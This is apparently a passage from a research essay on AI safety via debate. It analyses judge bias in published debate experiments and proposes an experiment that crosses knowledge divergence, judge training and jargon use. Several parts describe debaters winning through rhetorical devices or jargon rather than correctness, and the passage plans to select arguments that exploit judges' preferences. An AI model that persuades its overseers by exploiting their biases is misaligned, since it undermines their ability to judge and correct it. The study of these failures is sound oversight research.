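*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the theory to study five language models as judges of restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one, in which case a visible review always exposed the mistake. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending system claimed to have checked its work. When its claims became more detailed, the judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

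The judges had become more suspicious, but the detailed claims had not made them worse at finding mistakes. They rejected almost every bad recommendation throughout, while the share of good ones they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Their d′ did not decline, but their criterion shifted towards rejection.

The remedy depends on whether the judge's sensitivity or criterion has changed. Low sensitivity calls for giving the judge more knowledge or better evidence, or replacing it with a more capable one, while a shifted criterion calls for having the judge demand more or less proof before deciding. Chen and colleagues found that about 60% of the wrongful rejections came with the complaint that the judge could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint and cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two-thirds.

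The best criterion also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. By the study's estimate, the more suspicious judges would be worth having only if accepting a bad recommendation were about 15 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The study is limited as evidence about debate because the judges caught nearly every mistake, which makes d′ hard to estimate precisely, three of the five models accounted for most of the shift, and no people took part.

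The human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* chose the first speaker in 63% of debates where that speaker was right and 59% where that speaker was wrong. The same calculation gives them a d′ of about 0.10 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.36) and a c of about −0.28. By comparison, a judge who has no preference for either speaker and is right 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, has a d′ of about 2.35.

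The detective-story judges thus had a clear preference for the first speaker and almost no ability to tell who was right. Removing this preference would raise their accuracy only to about 52%. Differences between the four stories may have distorted both estimates.

A liking for jargon is harder to detect than a preference for the first speaker, because it favours whichever side uses jargon. If the right and wrong sides use it equally often, the overall figures make it look like random error. The detective-story study's predictor X avoids this by recording which side used a device. Adding a second predictor, T, which is +1 when the first speaker is right and −1 otherwise, would separate all three influences:

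log-odds of choosing the first speaker = α + βX + τT.

Here α measures the preference for the first speaker, β the effect of a device and τ the effect of being right. The published estimate of β is 0.37, and the accuracy figures imply a τ of about 0.08. Using a device may therefore have helped a debater more than being right did. The evidence for this is weak because the 95% interval for τ, about −0.13 to 0.29, overlaps the one for β.

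### The information gap is not knowledge divergence

To test whether q changes with divergence, an experiment has to vary how much the debaters' knowledge differs. Most debate experiments have varied or created a gap between the debaters and the judge instead.

| Experiment | What the debaters knew | What the researchers varied | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Both read the same story | Debate or consultancy, human or AI debaters | People |
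| Khan and colleagues | Both read the same story | Debate or consultancy, persuasiveness | People and models |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two copies of one model | Debate or consultancy, judges' beliefs | People and models |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Two copies of one model | Debate or consultancy, panels, judges' beliefs | People and models |
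| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | Both had the same evidence | Rhetorical devices | People |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two different models | Protocol, judge's ability | Models |

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a story from the judge creates only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that they did not show that debate draws out everything the debaters know. In their 2024 experiment, Kenton and colleagues varied the task and the ability gap between debaters and judge, but not the difference between the debaters. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines judge accuracy as the accuracy after a debate between two identical copies of a model, so the definition rules out any divergence in the debaters' knowledge.

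Jiang and colleagues add that hiding information is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability. A judge can notice a contradiction in an argument about an unfamiliar text, but a sophisticated lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject. Their experiment comes closest to testing divergence because it paired different models, but they selected questions on which the models disagreed and did not measure how much the models' knowledge differed overall.

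Other researchers have varied the mix of models in teams that debate and then settle on an answer among themselves, with conflicting results. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), performance rose steadily as researchers gave the debaters different personas, then different underlying models, then both. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed pairs of small models did worse than the best team of identical models in six of eight comparisons. On one set of difficult questions, the share that at least one member of a mixed pair answered correctly fell from 74.7% to 65.0% during debate, but rose to 81.3% when the models instead reviewed their own answers separately.

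*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate with a simple majority vote in 230 mixed teams. The three models in each team either debated for three rounds or took a majority vote over nine separate answers. Debate did not beat the vote overall. Its disadvantage was largest in the least diverse teams and disappeared in the most diverse ones, which fits Young's view that divergence matters. On knowledge questions, many mixed teams beat their best member by at least ten percentage points, but voting without debate captured slightly more of this benefit at lower cost.

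These experiments show that pooling different models' answers can help, but they provide little evidence about q. No outside judge had to recognise the better answer, and swapping one model for another changes ability and style as well as knowledge. None of the experiments described here varied knowledge divergence with human judges.

### An experiment that crosses divergence with judge quality

A direct test could use invented cases based on the hospital example, so that neither models nor judges know the answers beforehand. Each case would have a medical file and a legal file, each containing six requirements for a good data-sharing plan. A plan would gain a point for each requirement it meets and lose a point for each requirement it invents.

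The debaters would be two copies of one model, and the researchers would control what each one reads.

| Divergence | Debater A reads | Debater B reads | Best score alone | Best joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both files | Both files | 12 | 12 |
| Partial | Medical file, half the legal file | Legal file, half the medical file | 9 | 12 |
| Full | Medical file | Legal file | 6 | 12 |

Judges would never see either file, so the information gap would stay the same while divergence changed. Giving the models files takes less compute and is more exact than fine-tuning them on different subjects, which Young considers the most natural test. If the test with files showed an effect, researchers could repeat it with fine-tuned models.

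Each debater would write a plan of up to 200 words, argue for three rounds and then revise the plan using anything it had learned. The debaters would be told to win. The word limit matters because adding rhetoric would mean cutting useful content, much as with Young's fixed-length arrows.

The judges would be people without medical or legal training. A random half would practise on other cases with feedback and receive a short guide to both subjects, to raise their sensitivity. In a random half of the debates, one side would use jargon, and that side would defend the better plan as often as the worse one. Crossing three levels of divergence with two levels of training and the presence or absence of jargon gives 12 conditions. The researchers would run every debate in both speaking orders, with different judges for each order.

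The main outcome would be the score of the plan the judge chose, minus the best score A achieved alone on the same case. Researchers should also record the score of the better final plan, whether or not the judge chose it, so that they can separate what the debaters gain by pooling knowledge from what the judges lose by choosing badly. Suppose A scores 9 alone, the better plan after a debate scores 10, and the judges' choices average 8.5. The main outcome is then a loss of half a point, which combines a one-point gain from pooling knowledge with a 1.5-point loss from the judges' choices.

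Another group of judges would choose between two plans that the models wrote separately, without a debate. Comparing them with the judges who saw a debate would show whether the arguments helped judges beyond the benefit of hearing from two sources. All judges would state their confidence, so researchers could see whether divergence lowers their accuracy without lowering their confidence.

The analysis could use the model with α, β and τ, with T recording which speaker has the better plan. If τ shrinks as divergence grows, judges are finding the better plan harder to recognise, and if β grows, they are relying more on style. When the two plans have equal scores, neither choice is wrong, so those debates would count towards the outcome but not towards the estimate of τ.

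The experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 330 verdicts at each of two levels of divergence to detect a fall in q from 75% to 65% with 80% power. They would need about 2,600 verdicts across four groups to detect whether training changes the size of that fall by ten percentage points. These figures assume independent verdicts, so repeated judgments of the same case would raise them. The experiment would need dozens of cases, far more than the four in the detective-story study.

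The condition without divergence (η = 0) would test the claim that a biased judge can still do harm. Each debater could write a perfect plan alone, so if the chosen plan scored lower when one side used jargon, the cause would be the judge's preference or the debaters' attempts to exploit it. Models that only follow instructions to win may exploit that preference clumsily, so a second stage could select the arguments that win most often with one group of judges and test them on another.
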